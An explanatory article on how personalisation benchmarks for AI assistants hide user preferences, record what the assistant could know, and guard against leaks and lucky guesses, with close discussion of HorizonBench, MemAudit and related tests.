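# Can an AI assistant act on preferences it has not been told? How personalisation benchmarks control and test what the assistant knows

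## What a hidden preference tests, and the rule that keeps it hidden

A personalised AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, is a chatbot or software agent that fits its answers and actions to the person using it. It draws on what that person has told it, in the current conversation or earlier ones, and sometimes on records of what they have done. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 post about ChatGPT's memory, a good memory carries useful context forward, follows preferences (someone who once mentioned being vegetarian should keep getting vegetarian suggestions) and stays up to date.

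People often leave their preferences out of a request. Someone who types "book me a table for Friday" probably has views about the food, the price and the noise, but mentions none of them. Personalisation benchmarks test how well assistants handle such requests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models.

### The parts of the test

These benchmarks differ a good deal in detail but share a basic setup. The designer writes down some preferences for an imaginary person and does not show these hidden preferences to the assistant under test. A second language model, the simulated user, is given the hidden preferences and replies to the assistant as that person. The assistant may also receive a history, meaning all the conversations and turns before the test question (some benchmarks supply a log of past bookings and purchases instead). A judge,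 which can be a language model or a human, scores the assistant's response.

Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, built a simple version with no history, known as a cold start. In its question-answering task, the simulated user has one to three preferences, such as "I avoid spicy foods", and asks for something, such as restaurants to try in Mumbai. The assistant may ask one question per turn, for up to ten turns. After each turn it drafts an answer, and the judge checks the draft against every hidden preference.

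Testing for a hidden preference works only if the simulated user and the assistant have different information. Otherwise, as *SimulatorArena* (2025) points out, the assistant could finish the task without engaging the user. *KnowU-Bench* (2026), which tests assistants that operate a phone, gives the profile of preferences and habits only to the simulated user and the timestamped log of past actions only to the assistant.

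Benchmark designers invent users mainly because real conversations do not record what the user wanted. If a real user accepts an Italian restaurant without comment, she may love Italian food, or she may have been in a hurry. In *HorizonBench*, a benchmark built on six-month conversation histories, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) argue formally that the same history can fit several different sequences of underlying preferences, so nobody can establish the right answer from real data. They choose the preferences first and generate the conversations from them. Changes of mind make real data even harder to use, because real dialogue collections lack preference histories with known turning points, as Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) observe in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) also lists privacy as a difficulty with using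 real preferences, profiles and conversations. Inventing the user also lets the designer control what the user discloses. In *MemAudit* (2026), synthetic profiles make it possible to check whether something the user disclosed ever became a memory the assistant could recover.

This approach makes the test less realistic. *BehaviorBench* (2026) takes its right answers from public records of real people's decisions, because synthetic behaviour may differ from real behaviour. That is a reasonable choice for predicting decisions, but it is less useful for testing whether an assistant can act on preferences it has not been told, because a record of what someone chose does not show what they had told an assistant beforehand.

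### The information constraint

A score from one of these tests is meaningful only if the designer controls what the assistant could have known at each moment. The rule for this, called the information constraint, is that an assistant may rely only on preferences it already knows or that the user has expressed earlier in the current conversation.

Li and colleagues state the rule in almost these terms in their prompt for writing conversations. The model that plans each conversation receives two lists, one of the user's preferences and one of what the assistant knows so far. The prompt restricts the assistant to preferences it already knows and preferences the user expressed earlier in that conversation, and ends with "THE ASSISTANT CANNOT APPEAL TO unexpressed preferences!"

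That sentence applies to the model that writes the conversations, which has all the information but must script a character who does not. The model under test never receives the prompt. It receives the finished conversations and a question, and is limited only by what those conversations contain.

The distinction matters because a writer can disobey an instruction. If the scripted assistant proposes a Sichuan restaurant before the user has mentioned food, the preference is then in the history, where the tested model can read it. A correct answer no longer shows what the designer intended. We call this a leak, meaning that a hidden preference reaches the assistant by a route other than the one the test is designed to measure.

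The constraint determines which of a tested model's answers had grounds. It cannot stop the model from guessing, since a model can always name a cuisine.

"Expressed" also covers more than "stated". HorizonBench has one style of conversation in which the user states every preference outright and another in which preferences come up only in passing remarks and anecdotes. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), the simulated user shows its preferences only through behaviour. A user who complains that last week's noodles had no kick has expressed a preference for spicy food without stating it. An expressed preference is therefore one that the user has conveyed, directly or indirectly, in a conversation the assistant can see.

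### One dinner, four situations

A user writes, "Book me a table for dinner on Friday." She has a cuisine in mind but doesn't mention it. What a good assistant should do next depends on what it has seen of her before.

| What the assistant can see | What success requires | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about food, in any conversation | Asking what she would like | Picking a restaurant and hoping |
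| "I nearly always go for Sichuan", ten minutes earlier in this conversation | Following the preference | Booking an Italian place |
| The same remark, six months ago | Remembering it | Asking her all over again |
| The same remark six months ago and, last month, news of a stomach ulcer; she now prefers mild food but has not said so | Inferring the change | Booking the Sichuan place |

When she has never mentioned food, her preference is what *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls "genuinely unobserved": the assistant can neither extract it from the history, however good its memory, nor reliably infer it. The assistant has to ask her about it, which is called elicitation. In *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), a benchmark of travel tasks, the simulated user never volunteers its preferences, so the assistant can learn them only by asking.

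Discovering a hidden preference by asking questions takes some skill. In the Mumbai example from Tsaknakis and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then about fine dining or casual places, and discovered the preference about spicy food only with its third question, about dietary restrictions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, asked less relevant questions about regional dishes and festivals and needed five questions.

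Testing whether an assistant follows a remark from ten minutes ago is a useful control, even though this looks trivial compared with following one from six months ago. If the assistant ignores a preference stated a few lines earlier, its failure on the older remark may have nothing to do with memory.

Commercial memory features routinely deal with remarks like the six-month-old one. OpenAI's help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives nearly the same example: if a user once mentioned liking Thai food, ChatGPT may take that into account when she later asks what to have for lunch. The page also warns that ChatGPT does not remember every detail of past chats. When the user has already mentioned a preference, asking her about cuisine is a mistake, though it was right for a user who had never mentioned food. Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *iPrefBench*, a test of assistants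 that carry out tasks on a simulated iPhone, observe that asking for details the history already supplies "defeats the purpose of autonomy".

Their example shows how both demands can apply to a single request. The user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The assistant can identify the restaurant from past reservations, so it should not ask which one. It cannot tell from them how many people are coming tomorrow or at what time, so it should ask about both.

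Changed preferences are harder to handle because an assistant can remember what the user said and still choose wrongly. Suppose a user says she likes Sichuan food and later mentions an ulcer, but never says that she now avoids spicy food. An assistant that relies on the first remark will book the wrong restaurant. Li and colleagues build their changed preferences this way, with a life event that the user mentions without stating the new preference.

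Success is harder to define here than in the other situations. An ulcer is a clear reason to avoid Sichuan food, but it is less clear what the user would want instead, so a designer who wants a single right answer has to pick an event that implies the new preference. Users may also be happy to be asked. Dey and colleagues showed annotators 500 dialogues and asked which kind of reply they preferred. When the user's preference was settled, 90.4% of choices were for acting on it directly. When newer evidence had overturned it, only 6.2% were for acting on the old preference, while 26.2% were for updating to the new evidence, 24.6% for checking first, 23.0% for hedging between options and 20.0% for asking. These results suggest that an assistant should at least notice that the old preference may no longer hold. Recommending a mild restaurant straight away is a stronger achievement, but a test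 that accepts only that sets a higher bar than many users would.

### Three routes to an untold preference

An assistant can match a preference that nobody has told it in only three ways. It can ask, infer the preference from indirect evidence such as past bookings, a complaint about noodles or an ulcer, or make a lucky guess. Only asking and inferring give the assistant grounds for what it does, but all three can lead to the same restaurant booking.

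A test that scores only the booking therefore cannot tell them apart, so designers have added other checks. Ning and colleagues label each missing detail in advance as either supported by the history or available only from the user, and score the assistant's questions separately from its bookings. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) also puts its memory questions to models that have seen no history, because correct answers in that condition cannot come from memory. In *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), the judge receives the facts the user revealed separately from the user's true profile, so it can distinguish a claim supported by what the user revealed from one that merely happens to be true.

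The line between inferring and guessing is not always sharp. Six Sichuan dinners out of the last eight are good evidence that a user likes Sichuan food, but a single one a year ago supports something closer to a hunch. Where a history gives weak or mixed support for a preference, Ning and colleagues' reviewers revise the data until the support is clear. This makes the scoring defensible, but it also makes the evidence clearer than it is for most people, so we can learn little from a good score about how an assistant handles weak or mixed evidence.

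Designers can make two opposite mistakes here. One is to blame an assistant for what it could not have known. Suppose the designer hides the Sichuan preference, supplies a history in which food never comes up and gives the assistant nobody to ask. If the judge then marks an Italian booking as a failure, the mark doesn't measure the assistant's ability, because even a perfect assistant would have had to guess. Ning and colleagues note that personalisation benchmarks with a user history often provide no one to answer questions. Such a setup is fair only for preferences the history reveals.

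The other error is to give credit for a guess. If the booking app offers five cuisines, an assistant that picks at random will be right one time in five. If 40% of the designer's invented users like Sichuan food, an assistant that always books Sichuan will score 40% without knowing anything about them. The success rate in Tsaknakis and colleagues has some of this weakness. Their judge passes any draft that satisfies the hidden preferences, so a list of Mumbai restaurants that happen to serve mild food counts as much as one the assistant chose after asking about spice.

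Figures from Ning and colleagues suggest that a model can meet hidden preferences in practice without asking about them. Kimi K3 asked for only 15.9% of the details that it could learn no other way, yet met 39.3% of the criteria that depended on them. The two percentages average over different things, so the gap between them does not measure how often the model guessed, but it is hard to explain unless some guesses or defaults happened to be right.

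Fixing one error can easily cause the other. If a designer adds more hints about Sichuan food to make the test fairer, the answer also becomes easier to guess from the question and its context. Removing the hints makes guessing harder, but may leave the assistant with no evidence of the preference.

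## Recording who knows what when the conversations are written

A designer has to know what information the assistant had received by any given day to avoid penalising it for what it could not know or crediting it for a guess. If the test spans months of conversation, the designer needs a dated record of that information.

For each preference, the record needs its true value, the date on which the user last expressed it, and what the assistant knows as a result. If a user's taste changes on a day when she doesn't mention it, the assistant's knowledge is out of date from then on.

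Li and colleagues formalise this. Let uₜ be the user's state at step t, which includes a personal profile and the current value of every preference, and let Hₜ be the history up to that step. The tested model receives Hₜ, but never uₜ, and has to identify the current value of one preference in uₜ. While writing the conversations, the generator also keeps a state aₜ for the scripted assistant. The information constraint is that a preference can enter aₜ from uₜ only through something the user conveys.

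### A record for the dinner example

Here is a record for the user who likes Sichuan food, develops an ulcer and later asks for a table on Friday.

| Day | What happens in the conversation | True preference | Last expressed | What the assistant knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She asks for help with a tax form | Sichuan | Never | Nothing about food |
| 10 | She says, "I nearly always go for Sichuan" | Sichuan | Day 10 | Sichuan |
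| 60 | She asks about running shoes | Sichuan | Day 10 | Sichuan |
| 160 | She mentions a stomach ulcer, but not what she now likes to eat | Mild food | Day 10 | Sichuan; the ulcer |
| 175 | She asks where to take her sister for lunch. The assistant replies, "You prefer mild food now, so try the Cantonese place" (BREAKS THE CONSTRAINT) | Mild food | Day 10 | Sichuan; the ulcer |
| 190 | She says, "Book me a table for dinner on Friday" (the test) | Mild food | Day 10 | Sichuan; the ulcer |

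The reply on day 175 leaks the user's preference for mild food, which nobody has told the assistant. On day 190 the tested model can copy the answer from that reply without connecting the ulcer with dinner. Only the user's own words update the last two columns, so they stay the same, and the designer would still treat the question as one that requires an inference.

A more careful line from the scripted assistant can cause the same problem. Suppose it had asked, "With the ulcer, would you like somewhere mild?" This breaks no rule, because she had already told it about the ulcer. If she says yes, she has expressed the new preference and the designer updates the record. If she changes the subject, the history still contains the inference that the tested model was supposed to make itself, so the designer should drop the test question in that case too.

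### How HorizonBench writes six months of conversation

Li and colleagues generated 57,390 conversations for 360 imaginary users, averaging about 4,300 turns per user. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, o3 and Gemini 3 Flash) each wrote the conversations for 120 users, which reduces the risk that the results depend on one model's writing habits.

The generator works from a graph (a network of linked items), which the tested model never receives. The items are the user's profile, social connections, life events and preferences, and the links run from one preference to others that depend on it. For example, dietary preferences affect restaurant choices, which affect plans for social outings.

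The generator first chooses an event for the next conversation, taking past events into account to avoid repetition in the user's life. The mix of events follows published figures on how people use AI chatbots: 26% emotional support, 26% collaborative storytelling and 22% romantic interaction. HorizonBench therefore includes many preferences about how the assistant should talk. For example, one user, who runs a restaurant in Philadelphia, at first likes emotional support in the form of stories, but prefers step-by-step action plans after she announces a run for city council.

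With a probability of 15%, a life event changes between two and five preferences at once. The generator gives the writer model a list of the preferences that are about to change and prompts it for one plausible event that would change them all, with a new value and a reason for each. The generator stores the event as the cause of each change and follows the links to find other preferences that may need updating. For example, an ulcer that changed what a user eats could also change how she plans her meals. The writer model then produces a short conversation in which the user mentions the event without stating any of the new values.

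The generator then fills in the two lists in the writer model's prompt. On day 175 of the dinner example, the user's current preferences, labelled "unknown to assistant until expressed", would include mild food, and the list of what the assistant knows would include Sichuan.

The model first writes an outline of which preferences come up, in what order and in what style. It then writes the dialogue turn by turn. Planning ahead lets it place the test question where it arises naturally.

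The dialogue prompt also controls how openly the user states preferences. In the direct mode, the user says things like "I strongly prefer X over Y". In the indirect mode, the hints should be so faint that, of ten readers, "at most 1-2 would pick up on the vague hint".

Once the user has hinted at a preference, the generator treats it as expressed and known to the assistant, although most human readers would have missed the hint. For conversations in this mode, the last column of the record therefore lists what the assistant had a chance to notice, which may be more than it knows.

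Li and colleagues made direct and indirect versions of the same conversations to compare the two styles fairly. They rewrote only the user turns that express a preference and the assistant turn right after each one. The assistant turn has to change because a reply like "Sichuan it is, then" would reveal what the user only hinted at. However, a later assistant turn that names the preference would remain unchanged and make the indirect version easier than it looks.

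After each conversation, the generator updates the date on which the user last expressed each preference that came up. By default, a preference can be tested once the user has gone 30 days without expressing it, and the generator is more likely to pick preferences with longer gaps. It then invents an occasion on which the chosen preference matters, such as a dinner.

### Why a life event does not reset the date

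In an example from Li and colleagues, a user expresses a preference on day 10 and a life event changes it on day 45. The generator can test the new value immediately, because the user last expressed the preference 35 days earlier. If the event reset the date, the test would have to wait until day 75.

The record would also be false, which is a bigger problem than the delay. The date of last expression is meant to track what the assistant has heard. A life event changes what is true of the user, but the assistant does not learn her new preference directly from it. In the dinner record, the ulcer therefore changes the true preference but leaves the date at day 10.

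Keeping the old date also leaves "Sichuan" as the last preference the user expressed. HorizonBench includes this old value among its wrong options to catch a model that simply looks up her latest statement.

The user sometimes expresses the new preference in a later conversation, before the test. Li and colleagues checked the generator's records for 200 questions about changed preferences and found that this had happened in 91 of them. In the other 109, the life event was the only evidence of the change. Both kinds of question are fair, but only the 109 require the model to infer a preference it has not been told. The model can answer the other 91 by following the newer of two statements. A designer without dated records could not have separated the two kinds.

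The record can also be wrong for a model that doesn't read the whole history. These histories average about 163,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and some exceed 250,000. When a history was too long for a model, Li and colleagues cut the earliest turns. If the user expressed a preference only in those turns, the record lists it as known to the assistant even though the model never saw it.

### Telling, withholding and checking

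Even when a record specifies what the assistant is supposed to know, the model writing the conversation can use other information in the assistant's lines. To guard against this, a designer can instruct the model not to use that information, withhold it from whichever model writes the assistant's lines, or check the finished text for violations.

HorizonBench relies on telling its writer model who knows what, since that model is given both lists. The paper's formulas suggest a stricter separation, in which each assistant turn depends on the assistant's own state, the user's latest message and the conversation so far, with no access to uₜ. But the turns also follow the outline, and the model that writes the outline is given both lists. If the outline has the assistant recommending a mild restaurant on day 175, the recommendation will appear in the dialogue even if the model writing that turn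 has no information about the user's stomach.

Neither the paper nor its appendices report how often the assistant uses something it has not been told. Three annotators rated nearly every question for how well the responses suited the situation, how realistic the conversation was and whether the assistant stayed in character. The ratings were almost perfect, but none of them covers this kind of violation. The filter that removes questions answerable without the full history cannot rule out such violations either, because a leak can be in a conversation that the filter leaves out.

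Li and colleagues counted how often the histories mention the old and new values of each changed preference. The new value came up more often than the old one in 66% to 71% of questions, depending on which model wrote the conversations. In their sample of 200, however, the user had expressed the new value after the event in only 46%. If that sample is typical, at least one changed preference in five has its new value somewhere in the history but no record of the user expressing it after the event. Many of these mentions may be coincidental, because values such as "joyful" are ordinary words. Others could be lines like the one on day 175. The published counts do not separate the user's words from the assistant's, so they do not show which mentions are which.

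There is also evidence that a writer with full knowledge tends to use it. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of generating the same social scenes with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B. In the first, one model wrote both characters. In the second, two models each played one character and kept that character's information private. When two strangers at a party tried to find out whether they had a friend in common, the friend's name first appeared 13% of the way through the conversation with a single writer and 39% of the way through with separate models. The single writer had its characters "guess" the right name almost at once. In a bargaining scene, the single writer reached a deal 94% of the time and the separate models 30%.

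The experiment shows the problem that a rule like HorizonBench's has to overcome, but it doesn't measure how well such a rule works, because it compared ways of writing a scene rather than prompts with and without the rule. The models it used are also now very old.

Using a more capable model to write the conversations may not solve the problem. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,410 dialogues between pairs of AI agents and found that more capable models leaked more of the sensitive information they held. Leakage also rose as much as threefold as conversations grew from one turn to six. The study is about privacy, where an agent has to judge what to tell someone else, and scripting a character who doesn't know something is a different task. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a more capable model will be better at withholding information.

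A safer method is to have a separate model write the assistant's lines and to give it only what the assistant knows. That model could then produce the remark on day 175 only by inference or luck. For HorizonBench, this would also mean keeping the model from seeing any outline that reveals the hidden list.

*Why Bother Me Again?* runs a live test in which the assistant sees the user's preferences only in her messages and in what its memory returns, except in the oracle condition. The paper also includes a table of what the simulated user, the assistant, the memory system and the judges can each see. Every benchmark of this kind should publish such a table. Zhou and colleagues asked for something similar in 2024, after they had to search another project's code to find out whether a single model had written all the characters.

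Withholding the user's preferences from the model that writes the assistant's turns has drawbacks. Human raters in the study by Zhou and colleagues found dialogues written by a single model more natural, partly because the separate models were long-winded. Current models may do better, but a designer who splits the writing between two models still gives up some control over where the conversation goes. The simulated user can also still reveal a preference unprompted, because the model playing the user needs the hidden list.

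*Why Bother Me Again?* uses automatic rules to check each of the simulated user's messages for text from the simulator's private instructions before the assistant receives it. A rejected message is sent back for rewriting, and the session becomes invalid if the message still fails after three more attempts. The rules rejected 43 messages, and the assistant received 21,093. Every delivered message passed the rules because the procedure requires it, so this is not evidence that the rules catch all such text.

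The researchers therefore also audited the messages after the experiments. They gathered 1,839 sentences: those that matched a list of suspicious phrases, others found by searching or reading nearby text, and a random sample of 450 unflagged sentences. Claude Opus 5.5 read each sentence alongside the assistant's preceding reply. People reviewed about 300 of the sentences, including every one the model had marked as a possible leak, and found no leaks.

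This is good evidence that leaks were rare, but it does not rule them out. Finding none in 450 random sentences is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7%, or some 300 of the roughly 48,800 sentences in those runs. The result concerns what a simulated user gave away, so it does not apply to HorizonBench, where the risk is that a scripted assistant uses what it should not know.

A similar check on HorizonBench would be practical because the dated records already exist. For each of its 2,484 questions about changed preferences, a checker could collect the assistant's lines about that preference from after the change, compare them with what the assistant knew on that date, and drop the question if any line reveals the answer. That is far less work than reading all 1.6 million turns. It is probably best to withhold the information first and then run the check anyway, because a model that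 has not seen the hidden list can still guess what is on it and say so.

A leak of the new value makes a HorizonBench question easier, so such leaks cannot explain why most models tested so far did badly. They would be a more serious worry for a model that did well, since some of its correct answers might come from reading the leaked value.

### How often people's preferences really change

The designer also has to decide how often preferences change. Li and colleagues set this rate at 15% and checked it by following 160 people for 13 weeks. In each of seven surveys, two weeks apart, participants described a new event they expected in the next two weeks, chose six of their preferences relevant to it and rated each on a seven-point scale. Two weeks later, they reported whether the event had happened and rated the same preferences again.

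An event counted as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 events that had taken place or were under way and had all six ratings, 17.5% met this standard.

That looks close to 15%, but the match depends heavily on the cut-off. The figure is 69.6% with a threshold of one point, 45.7% with two and 6.6% with four. Li and colleagues chose three points to capture large changes, which is reasonable because the generator makes preferences switch outright, and a one-point drift is much smaller than ceasing to like Sichuan food. The study therefore shows that 15% is a plausible setting for large changes, but not that it is the right one.

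It also does not show that the events caused the changes. People's ratings vary somewhat from one fortnight to the next even when little has happened. Events that were cancelled or delayed would have made a natural comparison, but Li and colleagues left them out of the estimate and report no rate of change for them. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the 17.5% is ordinary variation.

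The sample is also narrow. Of the 160 participants, 86.9% worked in data annotation or AI training, 87.5% reported a bachelor's degree, and all but one were between 18 and 39. People who rate things for a living may use a seven-point scale differently from other people, and retired people may have different, perhaps more settled, tastes.

The generator can favour changed preferences when it selects questions, so the exact rate at which its life events alter preferences matters less for the test. In the finished benchmark, 59% of the questions concern a preference that has changed. A model's overall score therefore depends much more on how it handles changes than it would if the questions followed that rate.

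## Making a hidden preference discoverable but not guessable

An assistant can pass a test question by guessing, or fail it because it had too little evidence, even when the record of what it knows is accurate. The designer therefore has to check that an assistant can answer the question with the evidence but not without it.

### What guessing alone can score

Suppose 50% of a benchmark's invented users prefer Sichuan food, 30% Italian and 20% Japanese, and the assistant has to pick one of the three. An assistant that knows these shares but nothing about the particular user can guess in several ways.

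| Strategy | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Pick a cuisine at random | 33% |
| Pick each cuisine as often as users prefer it | 38% |
| Always pick Sichuan | 50% |

A score of 55% on this test would be well above the random rate, but only five points above what an assistant gets by booking Sichuan for everyone. A benchmark should therefore also report the best score an assistant can get by making the same guess for every user. The designer can lower that baseline to 33% by making each cuisine the favourite of a third of the users, although this makes the population less realistic.

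Demographic details can raise the baseline again. If the designer's model assigned a taste for Sichuan food to 80% of the users from Chengdu, an assistant that learns a user is from Chengdu can guess that she likes it and be right 80% of the time, without any evidence of her own taste.

Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *PersonaMem-v2* by giving invented users some preferences that fit a stereotype, some that went against it and some that were neutral. The OpenAI models they tested were right 48.9% of the time on stereotypical preferences, 41.6% on neutral ones and 33.0% on those that went against the stereotype. These scores exclude questions filtered out because a model could answer them without the history. The filter probably missed the problem because the history reveals who the user is, which lets a model apply the stereotype. A stricter control would keep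 those personal details in the history and remove every conversation in which the preference came up.

Leaving out explicit demographic facts would not be enough either. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) found that models infer a user's demographics from stereotypical cues. In one example, Gemma 2 9B assumed that a man who discussed clothing design was a woman.

In a multiple-choice test, the answer options can also give the answer away. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model given the options but not the image or the question reached 51% accuracy on MMMU Pro, a visual test with ten options per question. Options written by language models seem to make this problem worse, and many personalisation benchmarks use such options.

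To keep a model from guessing the answer, benchmark designers usually make the options alike in everything except the feature being tested. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) describes a case in which a model could no longer succeed from the options alone once their content was similar. The paper also argues that succeeding without the question is not always a flaw, because a model may infer the question by legitimate reasoning. That defence is weaker for hidden preferences, because even if the model infers the question perfectly, the question contains no information about what this user likes.

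In HorizonBench, the right option is the assistant's reply as the generator first wrote it, and the four wrong options are rewrites of that reply to suit other preferences. Any consistent difference in style between the original and the rewrites could therefore reveal the answer. Annotators who tried early versions also found options that meant the same thing, replies that did not express the intended preference, and replies that stated a number outright, such as "your spontaneity tolerance is at 0.6". Li and colleagues fixed these faults before release.

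In the published example, the Philadelphia restaurant owner is nervous about a debate and asks for "a confidence jolt". The five replies offer her a story, a three-step plan, questions to reflect on, quick tips or calming words. These options are well matched because any of them could suit the moment, so a model needs information about her preference to choose between them.

### A filter that five models must fail

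To remove guessable questions, Li and colleagues gave each candidate question to five models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash, o4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6) without the full history. They kept a question only if all five models chose a wrong option. Of 45,006 candidates, they kept 4,245 (9.4%).

If the five models had guessed independently and at random among five options, each would have been wrong with probability 0.8, and all five with probability 0.8⁵, or 32.8%. About 14,700 candidate questions would then have survived, more than three times the actual number. The models must therefore have done considerably better than chance, evidently because many candidates contained clues to their own answers. If the models were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each was right on about 38% of the candidates. But models often make the same mistakes, so all five fail together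 more often, and their accuracy may have been higher still.

By the same calculation, random guessing would have eliminated 67% of the questions even if none had contained a clue to its answer. The filter is therefore wasteful, because a rejected question may have been good. A guessable question can also survive if all five models happen to miss it.

The models' prompt did include some of the history, namely the current conversation and a number of "intermediate" ones, a term the paper does not define. If these conversations sometimes included the life event behind a changed preference, the filter would have tended to reject questions whose answer follows clearly from the event and keep those whose answer is harder to infer.

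The prompt also tells the models not to use "stereotypes or demographic assumptions". This is sensible for an assistant but odd for a filter, because a model that obeys will fail questions that a stereotype would have answered, and those questions will then pass the filter. It would be better here to encourage the models to guess by any means they can.

### Why a model can score below chance

The filter also changes what a score means, because the reply that the five models chose without the full history is always wrong in the finished benchmark. Suppose all five choose calming words as the best reply to the restaurant owner. The filter removes the question if calming words are the right answer and keeps it if the right answer is the story.

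A tested model with similar tastes will do badly on questions where it finds no useful evidence in the history and picks the reply that looks best. It could score close to zero on these questions, while random guessing would score 20%.

Ten of the 25 models tested scored below 20% overall. GPT-5 scored only 15.4% and GPT-5 mini 13.3% on preferences that had never changed, so outdated preferences cannot fully explain the low scores.

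These scores are consistent with the models having learned something from the history. Four of the five models used in the filter were also among the 25 tested. The filter kept only questions that all four had answered wrongly without the full history. With the full history, they scored between 15.3% and 25.8%. The appropriate baseline for them is therefore close to zero, though probably slightly above it, because they would have answered some questions correctly by luck on a second attempt without the history.

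The other 21 models have no such baseline. Running every tested model on the finished questions without the history would provide one, but Li and colleagues don't report doing this. The difference between a model's two scores would show how much the history helped it.

A looser filter kept a question if at least three of the five models got it wrong. Average accuracy rose from 27.0% on the strictly filtered questions written by o3 to 38.9% on the looser set. Every model scored higher, and the number scoring below 20% fell from eleven to four. Scores rose because the looser set included questions that one or two of the filtering models had answered correctly without the history, not because the models had become better at using it.

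HorizonBench's absolute scores therefore depend heavily on a setting its designers chose, and they are not directly comparable with scores on another benchmark. The setting can also change the rankings. Claude 3.5 Haiku came second on the strict set and sixth on the looser one.

An older study of language tests, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), found that filtering a test with stronger models lowered the scores of all the models tested. It also warned that a filtered test can be unfairly hard for a model built on the same base as the filtering model. Such unfairness does not seem to explain the overall pattern in HorizonBench, where Claude models took the top three places even though two related models were used in the filter.

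### Whether the evidence is enough

If five models fail a question, the answer may be well hidden or the answer key may be wrong. *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark on another subject that also used models to screen questions, treats items that every model missed as potentially "difficult, ambiguous, or invalid" and needing manual review.

A filter that keeps only such questions can make a rare fault common. Suppose 2% of HorizonBench's 45,006 candidate questions had a wrong answer key and all of those faulty questions passed the filter. These 900 questions would make up 21% of the finished benchmark.

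Li and colleagues therefore checked separately whether the new preference follows from the life event and whether the right option expresses that preference.

The first check used a sample of 60 questions about changed preferences. Three annotators saw the user's profile, the old preference and what the user said in the conversation about the life event, then chose which of five values described the user after the event. A majority picked the designated value for 86.7% of the questions, and all three did so for 70.0%. Where the life event was the only evidence of the change, a majority picked the designated value for 83.3%.

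These are good results, since random picks would be right 20% of the time. But the sample is small (the 95% interval around 86.7% runs from about 76% to 93%), and the annotators had an easier task than the tested models. They received the relevant conversation and knew which preference was at issue and what its old value was. An annotator who assumed the event had changed that preference could rule out the old value.

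For the second check, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon read 5,000 answer options, one at a time and without any history, and named the preference that each expressed. They named the intended one for 81.6% and 82.0% of the options, respectively. Almost one option in five did not clearly convey what its writer intended, although some of the misses may be the models' own errors, and comparing five replies side by side may be easier than labelling one alone.

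Nobody checked whether a person who reads the whole history would choose the marked answer. Li and colleagues consider this impractical because each history is about as long as a 400-page book. So another conversation might contradict the new preference or support one of the wrong options without the annotators having seen it. Their study also left out preferences that had never changed.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues took 200 questions about changed preferences, gave the models only the relevant conversations and added a sentence in which the user states her new preference outright. GPT-6 Astra chose the right reply only 49.0% of the time, and Gemini 4 Argon 69.0%. The old preference was still in the conversations and may have misled the models. The filter may also have left many questions whose right answer looks unattractive. Either way, some of the errors on this benchmark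 have little to do with finding or inferring the preference.

*CUE-Mem* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an assistant can learn about a user from background details in photos and voice messages, such as pet supplies at the edge of a selfie. Its histories are shorter, averaging about 290 turns per user, so people could check them more thoroughly by reading them in full.

Their filter is much milder. Two models each try every question three times without the history, and the filter removes a question only if all six answers are right. With four options per question, random guesses would all be right only about once in 4,100 questions, so the filter rarely discards a good question by chance. But it keeps questions that the models guess correctly five times out of six.

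The researchers also report scores without the history, which show how much the models can still guess. On the questions that test memory, the two models averaged between 25.7% and 30.0% without the history, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. With the relevant evidence in plain text, they averaged between 78.4% and 85.0%. People who read the whole history as text, with descriptions in place of the images and sounds, scored about 83%.

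People who received the original images and sounds did much worse on the background details. They answered 54.2% of those questions correctly from the full history and 87.9% when shown only the relevant items. The evidence was sufficient, but people often overlooked it. A model that misses such details may therefore be failing at something people also find hard.

### MemAudit: tasks that invite a trait without naming it

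*MemAudit* avoids the problem of answer options by using open conversations. It has 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden traits (1,550 in all) covering skills, knowledge, past experiences, self-image and preferences about how an assistant should help. The model that invents the users selects only traits on which a user has a clear stance, so scores are probably higher than they would be with randomly selected traits.

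For each trait, a model writes the first message of a conversation. The message has to be an ordinary request for help on a related topic, and the trait should appear only in the user's later replies. If the trait is careful record-keeping, a request to "keep better track of service calls" reveals it. For a trait such as how the user escalates problems, the user can ask how to handle a problem that is "bigger than a simple fix", since almost anyone might ask that.

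Another model then acts as a blind critic. Given only the message and the general category of the trait, it guesses what the message reveals about its sender. The message passes if people with very different traits could plausibly have sent it. Otherwise an editor model rewrites it.

In the dinner example, "Where can I get something really fiery on Friday?" would fail because it gives away the user's taste. "I can't decide between three places for Friday" would pass, and the user might reveal her taste later, when she explains what is wrong with a suggestion.

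After a user's 31 conversations, a model reads what the assistant's memory system has stored and describes each hidden trait in a few words. A judge scores how well each description matches the trait, from 0 to 1. The researchers compared four assistants that had different memory systems to one without memory.

All five completed at least 99.8% of the tasks, so task success did not show what an assistant had learned. For three of the memory systems, the average recovery score was between 0.61 and 0.62 when the model could read everything in memory. The fourth system stored too much text for the model to read at once. When the model saw only the five items returned by each system's own search, the four systems averaged between 0.47 and 0.54.

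Preferences about how to help were the easiest to recover, at 0.72 to 0.74 with search, while past experiences scored only 0.23 to 0.35. Users often state these preferences as instructions, such as asking for a firmer or less generic draft, so a high score mainly shows that the system kept what the user said openly.

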